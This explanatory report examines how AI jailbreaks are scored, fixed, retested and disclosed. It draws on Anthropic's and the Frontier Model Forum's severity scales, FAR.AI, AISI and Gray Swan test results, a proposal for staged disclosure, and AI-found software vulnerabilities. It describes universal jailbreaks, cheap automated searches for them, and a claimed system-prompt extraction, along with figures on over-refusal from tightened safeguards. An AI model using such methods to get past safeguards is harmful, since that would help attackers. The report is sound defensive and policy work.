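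US officials, who were worried about Mythos's abilities, would presumably have given a much higher score for capability gain. If the bypass reliably produced exploits that only Mythos could write, the gain would be 4 on Anthropic's scale and 3 on the Forum's. Neither side published evidence on whether it did.

A scale would therefore not have settled the argument in June, but it might have narrowed it to a question people could test. Testers could have run the bypass on new and difficult flaws, then given other models the same tasks and number of attempts. Anthropic would still need to clarify whether assessors should score what a finder has demonstrated or what the technique could plausibly unlock. Scoring only the demonstration would penalize careful finders who stop early, including those whose safe harbor allows only the minimum needed to prove a flaw.

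### How better models lower the rating

Both scales measure capability gain against what attackers already have. As public models improve, old jailbreaks will lose points without anyone fixing them.

Anthropic intends this. It argues that if many widely available models can find a vulnerability, letting Fable find it too is beneficial because defenders can then fix it. Blocking the request would hinder defenders somewhat and barely slow attackers. Rating jailbreaks this way is sensible for deciding which to fix first, but the ratings are a poor guide to how dangerous the world has become, because they can fall as attackers' tools get better.

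Scoring each jailbreak against what was already available can also hide a large cumulative gain for attackers. Suppose each new model is slightly better at hacking than the previous one, and someone jailbreaks every model shortly after release. Each jailbreak adds only a little to what was available the month before, so it gets a low score. After two years, attackers may have gained a great deal without any jailbreak receiving a high score. Assessors could guard against this by recording what each jailbreak enables in absolute terms, along with the date and the tools they used for comparison.

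The draft also does not make clear what counts as an available tool. Anthropic mentions scanners, public exploit frameworks and comparable "publicly deployed resources", which would cover another company's model. But the draft does not specify whether to compare against that model with its safeguards working or after someone has jailbroken it.

This could affect many ratings, because safeguards vary widely between models. In July, FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models, covering hacking as well as chemical, biological and other weapons. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and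 $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI found none in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200 on each.

If a jailbroken Grok counts as an available tool, an attacker who jailbreaks Fable gains only what Fable can do that Grok can't. One company's weak safeguards would therefore lower the severity ratings of flaws in other companies' models. There is some logic to this, because an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere for $58 gains little from the jailbreak.

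Taken further, though, the same logic could mean that no developer has to fix a serious jailbreak. Suppose Dana's jailbreak, the hypothetical one that worked on three developers' models, unblocks something that no other tool can do. Each developer could score the capability gain as zero because an attacker can get the same answers from the other two models. Assessors should therefore at least exclude from the comparison any model that the same technique has broken. Comparing against models with working safeguards would be simpler and harder to manipulate.

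An earlier score from Mozilla's 0DIN treats spread across companies as a reason for more concern. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score runs from 0 to 10 and combines four proportions with fixed weights: the share of tested vendors affected (25%), the share of models affected (15%), the share of harmful subjects for which the technique works (30%), and the average fidelity of the answers, a measure of how well they match the harmful request (30%). Take a jailbreak that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity. It scores:

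10 × (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.667 + 0.30 × 0.8) = 6.95

Scoring with 0DIN's formula is mostly counting, so two people with the same test results should get nearly the same number. But the formula doesn't compare a jailbreak with existing tools, so one that got every model to repeat information from a public textbook could score very highly. Anthropic and the Forum ask how much a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, which is more important but harder to answer consistently.

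### How secrecy lowers the rating

Both scales give a jailbreak a lower score while it is hard for attackers to obtain than after it is published. This accurately describes current risk, because if only Amazon and Anthropic know a method, criminals can't use it unless they find it themselves.

Anthropic's rating is a risky basis for deciding how quickly to fix a flaw, because it is lowest before the flaw is published, when a fix does the most good. A developer could use the low rating to justify waiting. Unfortunately, the finder could then make the fix more urgent by publishing the flaw.

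A zero for discoverability also assumes that nobody else will find the technique. FAR.AI's results make that doubtful for weakly protected models. Random combinations of public techniques, without human guidance, produced 63 universal jailbreaks in Grok and 18 in Gemini. Even if a finder keeps one of these secret, an attacker could rediscover it with a short automated search.

CVSS assessors, by contrast, start by assuming the worst about current threats. A jailbreak scale could adopt this idea by rating each finding twice, once for the present and once as if the method were already public. If the first rating were CJS-1 and the second CJS-3, the developer would know it had a serious problem and some time to deal with it.

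Assessors could also replace some of their guesswork with the cost of finding a jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) presents FAR.AI's test as an estimate of what an attacker would need to spend to jailbreak each model reliably. A figure such as $58 is easier to check than an assessor's opinion that a method is "easy to find". However, the figure depends on the search method, and FAR.AI used a basic one. Its search found nothing in GPT-5.6 Sol, for which Barton-Cooper and Gleave report a universal jailbreak.

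### Factors the scales leave out

Resilient Cyber warns that security teams spent years misusing CVSS as their main guide to what to fix. It cites research finding that prioritizing by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking flaws at random. CISA's new patching order reflects the same lesson, since one of its four tests is whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

None of the four components on either jailbreak scale covers whether attackers are already using the jailbreak. Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Discoverability is the closest component, but a technique can be available without anyone using it, or a single criminal group can use one that nobody else knows. The developer of a hosted model can search its own records for signs of the reported method. Anthropic's open-ended list of reasons for raising a rating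 could include evidence of real attacks, but requiring a check for such evidence would be safer.

Software defenders can also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that patching based on EPSS can reduce risk as much as patching based on CVSS, with an eighth of the work. A similar system for jailbreaks would need a large record of which jailbreaks attackers had used. Developers hold most of that evidence privately, so nobody else could build the system without their help.

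Another complaint is that the scales don't account for where a model is running. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer service chatbot with a model that can change a company's live systems on its own. The same jailbreak could be harmless in the first and disastrous in the second. Kumari reports that Microsoft, itself a member of the Forum, also wants people to judge an incident by consequences such as unauthorized access or automated actions, rather than by the technique alone.

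This criticism applies mainly when an attacker turns a company's own AI agent against it. The danger then depends on what the agent can access, which the model's developer may not know. But Anthropic designed its scale mostly for cases where the user is the attacker and the victim is someone else. A criminal who wants exploit code can use an ordinary account and supply their own tools, so the safeguards on a particular company's chatbot matter much less.

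The two cases could share a scale if the developer rated the jailbreak and each company using the model adjusted the rating for its own systems. CVSS allows such adjustments, but Resilient Cyber expects that most organizations won't adjust jailbreak ratings, just as most didn't adjust CVSS scores.

### Who assigns the rating

The companies that build the models wrote both scales and have an interest in low ratings. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining their own scoring systems, which some do. Moving the work from Anthropic to the Forum brings in more companies but doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the Forum's members are developers too.

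Developers need to be involved because they can run the model without its safeguards to see what a jailbreak might unlock, and they can check how many users have tried it. An outside finder usually can't do either. But it is a problem when the same company runs the comparison tests, scores the result and keeps the details private. In the Amazon case, Anthropic's own tests would produce the zero that ends the scoring.

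Anthropic's scale is meant to let developers and governments discuss the risk of a jailbreak in consistent terms. Anthropic describes it as an early draft and has asked academics, civil society, governments and other companies for criticism. Some of the complaints about the scale's wording may therefore be addressed in a later version. But neither Anthropic's request for comments nor the Forum's settles who should do the grading.

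Resilient Cyber recommends moving the work to a body with wider membership, such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks. OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8, which also covers problems such as poisoned training data and misaligned agents. Its founding members include people from NIST, the NSA and CISA, and from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The article's writer is also a founding member, so the recommendation is not neutral, but the membership is broader than the Forum's. The article also warns that if every developer and regulator had a separate scale, security teams would have to translate between them.

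A new owner would make the ratings consistent only if different people could apply the scale in the same way. No test of this appears to be public for either scale. Anthropic's worked examples are useful guidance on how its own staff would score a case, but they don't show whether a government analyst or an outside researcher would agree.

Small disagreements between assessors could matter a great deal. If one assessor scores a jailbreak one point higher than another on each of Anthropic's four axes, their totals differ by four. Disagreeing over whether capability gain is 0 or 1 can matter even more, because the assessor who gives it 0 stops at CJS-0, while the other goes on to add up the remaining scores.

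The Forum could check for this while testing version 1.0 by giving the same 30 jailbreaks to assessors from developers, government institutes and independent testing groups. The assessors would score each jailbreak without seeing each other's answers, and the Forum would publish how often they agreed on each component. The set should include borderline cases such as Amazon's, since agreement on obviously trivial or catastrophic jailbreaks would prove little. If the developers' assessors consistently gave lower scores for capability gain than everyone else, that would be good evidence for moving the final decision to someone outside the company.

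## Fixing a jailbreak, and when the finder may publish

Once a developer accepts that a jailbreak is serious, it has to stop people from using the jailbreak. A software patch usually removes the error that an attack depends on. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) explains that Vassilev's proof means no fix for jailbreaks can be this complete, though the proof doesn't help attackers find a prompt that works. He therefore recommends that developers search constantly for new jailbreaks, update their safeguards after each discovery, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. He wants finding a new jailbreak to take more resources than attackers have.

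By that standard, a developer has fixed a jailbreak once the method and its close variants are too unreliable or expensive to use. Such a fix is harder to confirm than a software patch, and it leaves the finder with no obvious publication date.

### Ways to fix a jailbreak

Developers can respond to a jailbreak in five main ways. They rarely publish how long their fixes take, so the speeds in this table are rough estimates.

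| Response | Speed | What it leaves open | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain a classifier | Days to weeks | Variants unlike the training examples | More false alarms on similar harmless requests |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months, often with the next release | New kinds of jailbreak | More refusals, and possibly worse answers elsewhere |
| Watch for misuse | Hours to days | Harm done before anyone reacts | Less privacy and some interrupted work |
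| Close accounts | Minutes per account | The jailbreak itself, which other people can still use | Some innocent people lose their accounts |
| Narrow access | Minutes to hours | Misuse by approved users or through stolen accounts | Everyone else loses the capability |

Retraining a classifier is often the best first step because the developer doesn't have to change the model itself. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with the model, describes two stages of checking. A fast classifier identifies conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking, and a slower model then checks whether an answer belongs to a banned category. For the larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which read patterns inside the model as it writes. If a pattern suggests a harmful answer, the system pauses the text until another check finishes. This could help against disguised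 requests because the classifier doesn't rely only on the user's wording. But OpenAI has to train activation classifiers separately for each model, so a fix for one doesn't automatically protect the next.

The Decoder noted that Anthropic's fix for the Amazon finding caused more false alarms, as such fixes usually do. Even before the fix, Anthropic had acknowledged that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad.

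Retraining a model can make it better at refusing jailbreaks in general. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the improvement to new training techniques. However, people who kept using Sol would not have benefited from Astra's training.

OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool". Its system card lists several milder options than closing an account: more monitoring, stricter blocking, removing access to advanced cyber or biology capabilities, or asking the user to apply for verified access. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can also attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can restrict one person without cutting off the whole product.

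Stricter blocking on a tester's account can distort the results. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, the model has an adjustable refusal boundary and refuses most of the dual-use work it normally allows when OpenAI considers an account higher risk. A researcher whose tests trigger this setting may report that a jailbreak has stopped working when it still works on ordinary accounts.

OpenAI also limited access when it prepared to release Astra. It initially let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work and planned to add more defenders later. Limiting access contains the risk quickly, but it is a poor long-term fix if most defenders never qualify.

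Classifiers and account restrictions work better together. OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work on only one task, because a serious cyberattack requires dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. Suppose an attack needs 50 answers, and a jailbreak gets each one past the safeguards 90% of the time. The chance of getting all 50 without a block is about 0.5%, but an attacker who can retry each blocked step needs only about 56 requests on average. An imperfect classifier is therefore much more useful if the developer also notices the five or six blocked requests and restricts the account.

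### Checking that a fix works

The first check is to repeat the original attack, but a few failed attempts prove little. If an engineer wants 95% confidence that a jailbreak now works less than 1% of the time, they need 299 independent attempts without a success. They should also run the attack on the old version to check that they reproduced the finder's method correctly.

OpenAI did a version of this before launching GPT-5.6. It searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's hacking ability. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI improved the safeguards,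 it succeeded on none.

That result is good evidence about one attack. To learn whether the fix covers the underlying weakness, testers also need to try variants, such as different wording, other languages, longer conversations and new tasks. The developer shouldn't see all of these variants in advance, because it could train a classifier to recognize them and still miss new ones. Transluce reserves the right to withhold some of its attack prompts from developers for this reason, and any finder could do the same.

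A fix also needs testing on harmless work. The Astra system card gives figures for biology, where OpenAI made its model much stricter. The share of unsafe answers to requests in the most severe category fell from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% for Astra, but the share of harmless requests that the model needlessly refused doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%. That is probably a good trade when the risk is biological weapons. OpenAI's shorter safety overview reports that Astra improved on both harmful and harmless requests in higher-risk scenarios, but an overall result like this can hide a loss in one subject.

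For a cyber jailbreak, the harmless tasks should include normal security work. OpenAI tested whether its models could find, analyze and patch vulnerabilities under different safeguards. Sol and Astra both completed all of these tasks with the relaxed safeguards of Daybreak Blue, but not with the standard safeguards, which must have blocked some defensive work. Developers could publish the share of such tasks a model completes before and after each fix, so that defenders would know how much of their work the fix blocks.

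An outside tester should check the version that the public will use. When AISI tested the earlier GPT-5.5, it found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work, and OpenAI responded with a fix. A configuration problem then prevented AISI from verifying the fix, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. At that point, nobody outside OpenAI could confirm whether the fix worked.

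Developers also have to retest old jailbreaks after they update a model, its classifiers or the instructions it receives, because any of these changes can undo a fix. OpenAI says it checked Astra against the jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password manager company 1Password, told Help Net Security that such updates should automatically trigger a set of test attacks. Running these tests would be a small burden compared with waiting for an outside researcher to discover that an old method works again.

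### How well current safeguards hold

AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing that OpenAI had reported by the model's launch. It often developed them in only hours. Some worked throughout long tasks in which the model looked for vulnerabilities and developed exploits, and these appeared not to reduce its hacking ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

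FAR.AI's July comparison of four models seems to contradict this, because its search found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. The same search broke Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 cheaply. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok for cyberattacks alone at $24.

The two results are compatible because the testers had very different advantages. AISI's experts could read the reasoning of the system that checks GPT-5.6's answers, see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and watch in real time how the classifiers labeled each attempt. Real attackers don't have this information, so AISI's results are better evidence of whether weaknesses exist than of how easily an ordinary criminal could find one. FAR.AI's results are better evidence of the latter because they estimate what a low-effort attacker could do.

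Skill made a large difference even within FAR.AI's test. On Grok, 77% of expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6% of random ones, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*. FAR.AI warns that its dollar figures assume the attacker has its tools, and that a model that passed is not necessarily secure.

OpenAI's figures also show that it depends on several safeguards at once. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, its checking system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases but only 80.6% of the dangerous cyber cases, possibly because the same cyber request can serve attack or defence. The model itself might have refused some of the cyber cases that the checking system missed.

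All four models in FAR.AI's test now have successors. OpenAI's figures for Astra suggest real progress, but they come from the company's own tests. The security company Gray Swan publishes outside results for newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical | Biological |
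|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low for a single attempt, but an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards after 24 attempts, and past Gemini 4 Neon's after 11. A developer that notices repeated attempts could restrict the account before then. The figures don't cover hacking, and they can't be compared with FAR.AI's because one successful attempt is much less than a universal jailbreak.

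Gray Swan also ran a public contest from November 16 to 27. Its 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts to get past models' safeguards, and 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. Developers should therefore expect outsiders to keep finding flaws, even in well-protected models.

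### Existing rules on when to publish

The best-known disclosure deadline in software comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, including other companies' products. The team gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor fixes it in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so users can install the patch. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team normally publishes anyway.

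In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of earlier public notices. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report, and the deadline, but keeps the technical details private. Other companies that use the affected software then know to expect a patch.

Users of a hosted AI model have nothing to install, but delaying publication after the fix would still leave time to try variants of the jailbreak and let other developers check their own models.

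Transluce has a shorter limit for security vulnerabilities, which it treats differently from other flaws. It usually tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, but it may wait longer if both sides agree and the developer is making a real effort to fix the flaw. If it believes the flaw affects other companies' models, it may tell those companies too. Transluce counts a reproducible flaw as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to cause harm and would gain meaningful help from it, and a specific fix is feasible. This includes universal jailbreaks and the most serious safeguard failures in hacking or biology.

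Most other problems with a model's behavior, such as flattering or deceiving users, count as behavioral flaws. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make one in time, and whether secrecy would help the public. Publishing immediately may be better if the information helps people choose a safer product and is of little use to attackers.

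Google has argued that jailbreaks need long-term work. If a developer says this about a particular jailbreak, it suggests that no specific fix exists yet. Under the feasible-fix condition in Transluce's definition, the jailbreak could then count as a behavioral flaw, and the developer could lose the usual advance warning. Transluce could still keep the dangerous details secret, because its policy lets it withhold information that would do more harm than good.

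Transluce may also give no warning to a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives developers a reason to protect testers. But if a dangerous method came out before a fix, the public could suffer for the developer's bad behavior, so Transluce would need to use this exception carefully.

The NDAs in the OpenAI and Anthropic weapons bounties have no comparable deadline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's ban on disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the program without the company's consent, and OpenAI's statement that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." A finder may therefore be unable to disclose that a jailbreak existed, even years after the developer fixed it.

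Developers have good reason to keep working prompts for biological weapons secret indefinitely, but much less reason to hide how many jailbreaks they received or how long they took to fix them. Some researchers complained on the forum Hacker News that participants in OpenAI's program have no recourse if the company rejects their submission. A developer could decide a finding doesn't qualify for a reward and still prevent the finder from sharing it with anyone else.

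Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower NDAs covering the harmful answers and full prompts. Finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and could tell governments and other affected developers sooner. This would protect the information attackers most want without hiding the developer's record.

### Whether to set a fixed deadline

Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher known for jailbreaking new models, has faced this choice. In June 2026, he claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards soon after its launch and published what he described as the model's internal instructions. Anthropic replied that his examples didn't prove a real jailbreak, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. In July, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it, partly because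 he feared publishing it would lead to more model suspensions.

If his July claim was true, withholding the method kept it from attackers. But the public could not judge the claim, and secrecy alone would not have fixed the flaw. His reason also shows a weakness in deadlines, which put pressure on a developer only if the finder is willing to publish when they expire. If finders believe that publishing will take a useful model away from everyone, developers have less reason to expect them to publish.

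A fixed deadline is still valuable because an embargo that lasts until a complete fix may never end. The developer can always say it is still working on variants. Meanwhile, other people may find the same method, as AISI's quick results suggest, and finders who see no end to the delay may publish in anger or sell the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn of what can happen when a vendor threatens researchers or breaks its promises to them, citing an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities.

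Publishing a jailbreak helps potential victims less than publishing a software flaw does. A hospital that learns of a flaw in its email server can install a patch or disconnect the server. If it learns how to jailbreak an AI model, it can't stop a criminal from using that model against it. If the jailbreak helps someone make a biological weapon, potential victims may have no defense. Anyone with an account can copy the published prompt and try it immediately, and a small change to the prompt may get it past a new classifier.

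These objections apply mainly to publishing the method. The finder can keep the method private and still tell the public that a jailbreak exists, how serious it is and how long the developer has left it unfixed. A set deadline therefore makes sense for publishing those facts, but publication of the method should depend on whether the fix works.

### Publishing in stages

Finders could do this by publishing in three stages. The periods proposed below are based on the Project Zero and Transluce rules and would need testing on real cases.

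| Stage | When | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | About a week after a coordinator confirms the jailbreak | The developer, the model, the general type of harm, the report date and the deadline for the next stage |
| Severity and repair | After the fix, or 60 days after the report at the latest | The severity rating, the success rate before and after the fix, and how long it took, or a statement that there is no fix |
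| Method | 30 days after the fix passes an independent retest | An explanation of how the jailbreak worked, without harmful answers or ready-to-use prompts |

The first notice wouldn't help attackers much, because they can already assume that most models have some jailbreak, and the notice wouldn't tell them where to look. The notice would also give the finder a public date for the discovery, which matters if someone else later claims credit. The main risk is that officials would imagine something much worse than the finding. The coordinator should be ready to show them the evidence in private, and should confirm the jailbreak before announcing anything.

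The second stage needs a rating that people outside the developer can understand. Until the Frontier Model Forum finishes its framework, the coordinator could publish the draft's score for each component with a short explanation. Tom's Hardware notes that under this draft, developers should still use their normal policies to handle a jailbreak that scores zero. A notice should make this clear, or readers may take a low rating as proof that nothing needed fixing.

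The stages would separate good responses from bad ones. Suppose developer A fixes Dana's hypothetical jailbreak, which worked on models from three developers, in 12 days and B fixes it in 40, while C still has no fix after 60. The coordinator would publish all three results on day 60 but keep the method private, because anyone who read it could use it against C's model. A and B would get credit for their fixes, and C's customers could ask why C was taking longer.

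C might then ask for more time before the coordinator publishes the method. The coordinator should decide whether to grant it, because C benefits from keeping the method secret and Dana can't see C's internal tests. CERT/CC could act as coordinator if it had a formal agreement with the developers.

C should have to show what it has changed, how often the original attack still works, how well the new safeguards stop variants C hasn't seen, and how many harmless requests they block. It should also give a date for the remaining work. Dana should be able to submit her own results from an account C has agreed not to ban. If her results conflict with C's, an independent tester such as AISI could run the attack again.

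The coordinator could grant each extension for 30 days and note publicly that it had done so. If C provided no evidence, the coordinator should publish that fact but still withhold a method that could cause serious harm. This would put less pressure on C than threatening full publication, but it would damage C's reputation rather than expose people to attack.

Evidence that criminals are already using the jailbreak should speed up the first two stages. In software, active attacks are a reason to publish the technical details sooner, because defenders can use them to protect their systems. For most jailbreaks, the coordinator should instead warn the affected developers immediately and tell the public that attacks are happening. It could publish the method early if the details would help people detect the attacks, or if the method is already so widely known that secrecy no longer protects anyone.

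Some methods should never reach the third stage, such as one that still gets a downloadable model to give detailed help with a biological weapon. The finder could still publish the first two stages and share the details privately with qualified researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to change their bounty NDAs to allow even this limited disclosure.

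## Disclosing the software flaws that AI models find

A patch can permanently remove an ordinary software flaw, which is rarely true of a fix for a jailbreak. But AI models now find software flaws much faster than people can check and repair them. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Its public dashboard lists 37,966 possible vulnerabilities that the models found in the year to November 2, 2026. Maintainers, the people who look after each project's code, had patched 629 of them.

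### From a candidate to a patch

One flaw Claude found was in wolfSSL, a library that programs use to encrypt their connections. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a server's identity, and Anthropic's dashboard lists it as critical. A finding like this starts as a candidate, which *About this dashboard* defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that nobody has checked yet.

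Anthropic passes candidate flaws to six outside security firms. Their researchers reproduce each problem, decide whether it is a real flaw, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainer. They confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. This figure overstates how many reports were useful, since it includes flaws that someone had already reported and real flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity flaws, so the candidates that nobody has reviewed may contain a higher share of false alarms.

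Some duplicates still get reported. Anthropic's total of reported findings fell between October and November, partly because the company found that many were duplicates of others. Some maintainers had presumably received reports of the same flaw more than once.

Anthropic promises in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* to label reports that originated with an AI model. The company includes a proposed patch when it has one and offers to work with the maintainer on a version fit for release. The maintainer still has to check that the patch fixes the underlying error and doesn't break anything else.

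Before notifying the maintainer, Anthropic publicly lists only a date and a hash for each finding. The hash is a string of characters computed from the full details. It doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the details haven't changed. After sending the report, Anthropic adds the finding's status, severity ratings and discovery date to the list. The dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it posted the hash, so an outsider would need a saved copy of the list to prove when Anthropic knew about a flaw.

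After patching a flaw, the maintainer decides whether to publish an advisory. By November, Anthropic's findings had received 230 CVE numbers and 503 GitHub advisories, and some maintainers had released fixes without either.

### Where the queue forms

| Stage | Findings by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by the firm | 6,009 |
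| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic reported, 4,458 (87.6%) had no known patch. Some of the reports were only days old, so maintainers haven't necessarily ignored the unpatched flaws. Patched flaws still affect users who haven't installed the patch.

The candidates wait first for human review, which Anthropic calls the "rate limiting step". Averaged over the year, Claude produced about 104 candidates a day, the firms reviewed 17, and maintainers patched fewer than two. Anthropic also acknowledges that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they lack the capacity to report.

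Adding reviewers would mostly shift the backlog to the maintainers. Anthropic has already shifted part of it by sending 3,225 findings, or 63% of its reports, straight to maintainers without the outside firms' check. Some maintainers asked for unchecked findings, but Anthropic warns that the findings it sent directly may include false positives. Yet it promises in its disclosure policy that a human researcher has generally confirmed each finding. Anthropic's own staff may have reviewed many of the direct reports, but the dashboard doesn't show how many.

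Small teams or volunteers with no dedicated security staff maintain many of these projects, as Anthropic noted in an early post about the work. The dashboard lists 13 public CVE records for wolfSSL alone. For each flaw, someone who knows the code well has to judge the report, test a fix and release it for every supported version. That person also gets reports from other people who use AI models. FIRST expects about 66,000 new CVE records in 2026, according to GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software*, up from 48,171 in 2025.

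### The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most on deadlines. The table compares Anthropic's current policy with OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time before publication | 90 days for flaws reported in 2026. From January 1, 2027, 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for others | No fixed deadline. Usually waits for the vendor's or maintainer's consent |
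| Flaws already under attack | 7 days from 2027, with a possible 7-day extension | May publish without consent |
| Human review | A researcher generally confirms each finding | A security engineer reviews each report |
| Pace of reports | Tries to agree on a pace before sending a project large numbers | No limit stated |
| Help with the fix | A proposed patch where available | Steps or code to reproduce the flaw, but no promise of a patch |

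From January, maintainers will have a third as long as before to fix the most serious flaws. They can ask for 14 more days if they are making progress. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator and will still publish on schedule. These deadlines look ambitious because seven out of eight reported flaws have no known patch. But the totals don't show how long each flaw has been waiting, so it isn't possible to tell how many would have missed a 30-day deadline.

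At first, Anthropic did not always meet its longer deadline. In June, the security company VulnCheck counted 10 findings that Anthropic still had not disclosed after the 90-day limit, and 168 more that would reach the limit within 30 days.

The deadline also applies only after Anthropic has reported a flaw, so a confirmed flaw still waiting in Anthropic's queue has no deadline. Agreeing on a pace is considerate to volunteers, but it means Anthropic knows about a flaw for longer before telling the people who could fix it. Anthropic doesn't apply pacing to flaws that are under attack, and it could reasonably also exempt any critical flaw that a cheap model can find.

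Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch exists before publishing full technical details. That may be too short for many users, since the median time to a full fix is 43 days in Verizon's figures.

OpenAI's approach gives maintainers more control but outsiders less certainty. OpenAI can publish if it decides that a maintainer is unreachable or hasn't acted with "appropriate diligence". A volunteer who needs four months for a difficult fix may prefer this to a 30-day deadline, but users of a neglected product may prefer Anthropic's rule, because OpenAI could wait indefinitely to publish.

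Google's Project Zero shortens its usual 90-day disclosure deadline to seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. It is also testing early notices that name the affected product, including for flaws found by Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic keeps the affected project's name secret until the disclosure period ends. Google's notices help other companies prepare for a patch, but they may become riskier as models improve, because an attacker who learns that Big Sleep found a flaw in a particular product can use their own model to look for it.

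### Whether an embargo still helps

An embargo is useful only if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw before the patch arrives. Jeremy Stanley (2026) questioned that assumption in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an April 28 post to the open-source security mailing list oss-security. Open-source projects he works on were receiving a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw discovered this way, and to stop handling such flaws in secret.

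Stanley also worried about leaks through AI services. Companies may train their models on what users type, so a maintainer who asks a chatbot to help with a secret patch could make the flaw easier for another user to find. He suggested that maintainers shouldn't use language models to write patches or advisories for flaws under embargo.

Greg Dahlman (2026) disagreed with much of this the same day. He pointed out that flaws reported to the list's private channels can stay under embargo for at most 14 days, much less time than it takes to train a large model. He thought even 90 days was probably too short for training to be the main concern. He was more worried about AI coding tools, some of which can read a user's files without asking, so a maintainer could leak a report by leaving it in a folder that such a tool can open.

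Dahlman also distinguished between flaws by how much they cost to find. If someone found a flaw with a small model on a home computer, attackers could soon do the same, but rediscovery is less likely if Anthropic spent tens of thousands of dollars on computing to find it. Finders could state in each report which model they used and roughly how much the search cost, to help maintainers choose an embargo.

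His last objection was that dropping the embargo wouldn't produce patches any faster. He argued that models have become much better at writing working code but have improved more slowly at writing secure code, so finding flaws will speed up more than fixing them. Urgent public reports would also interrupt maintainers who are already behind.

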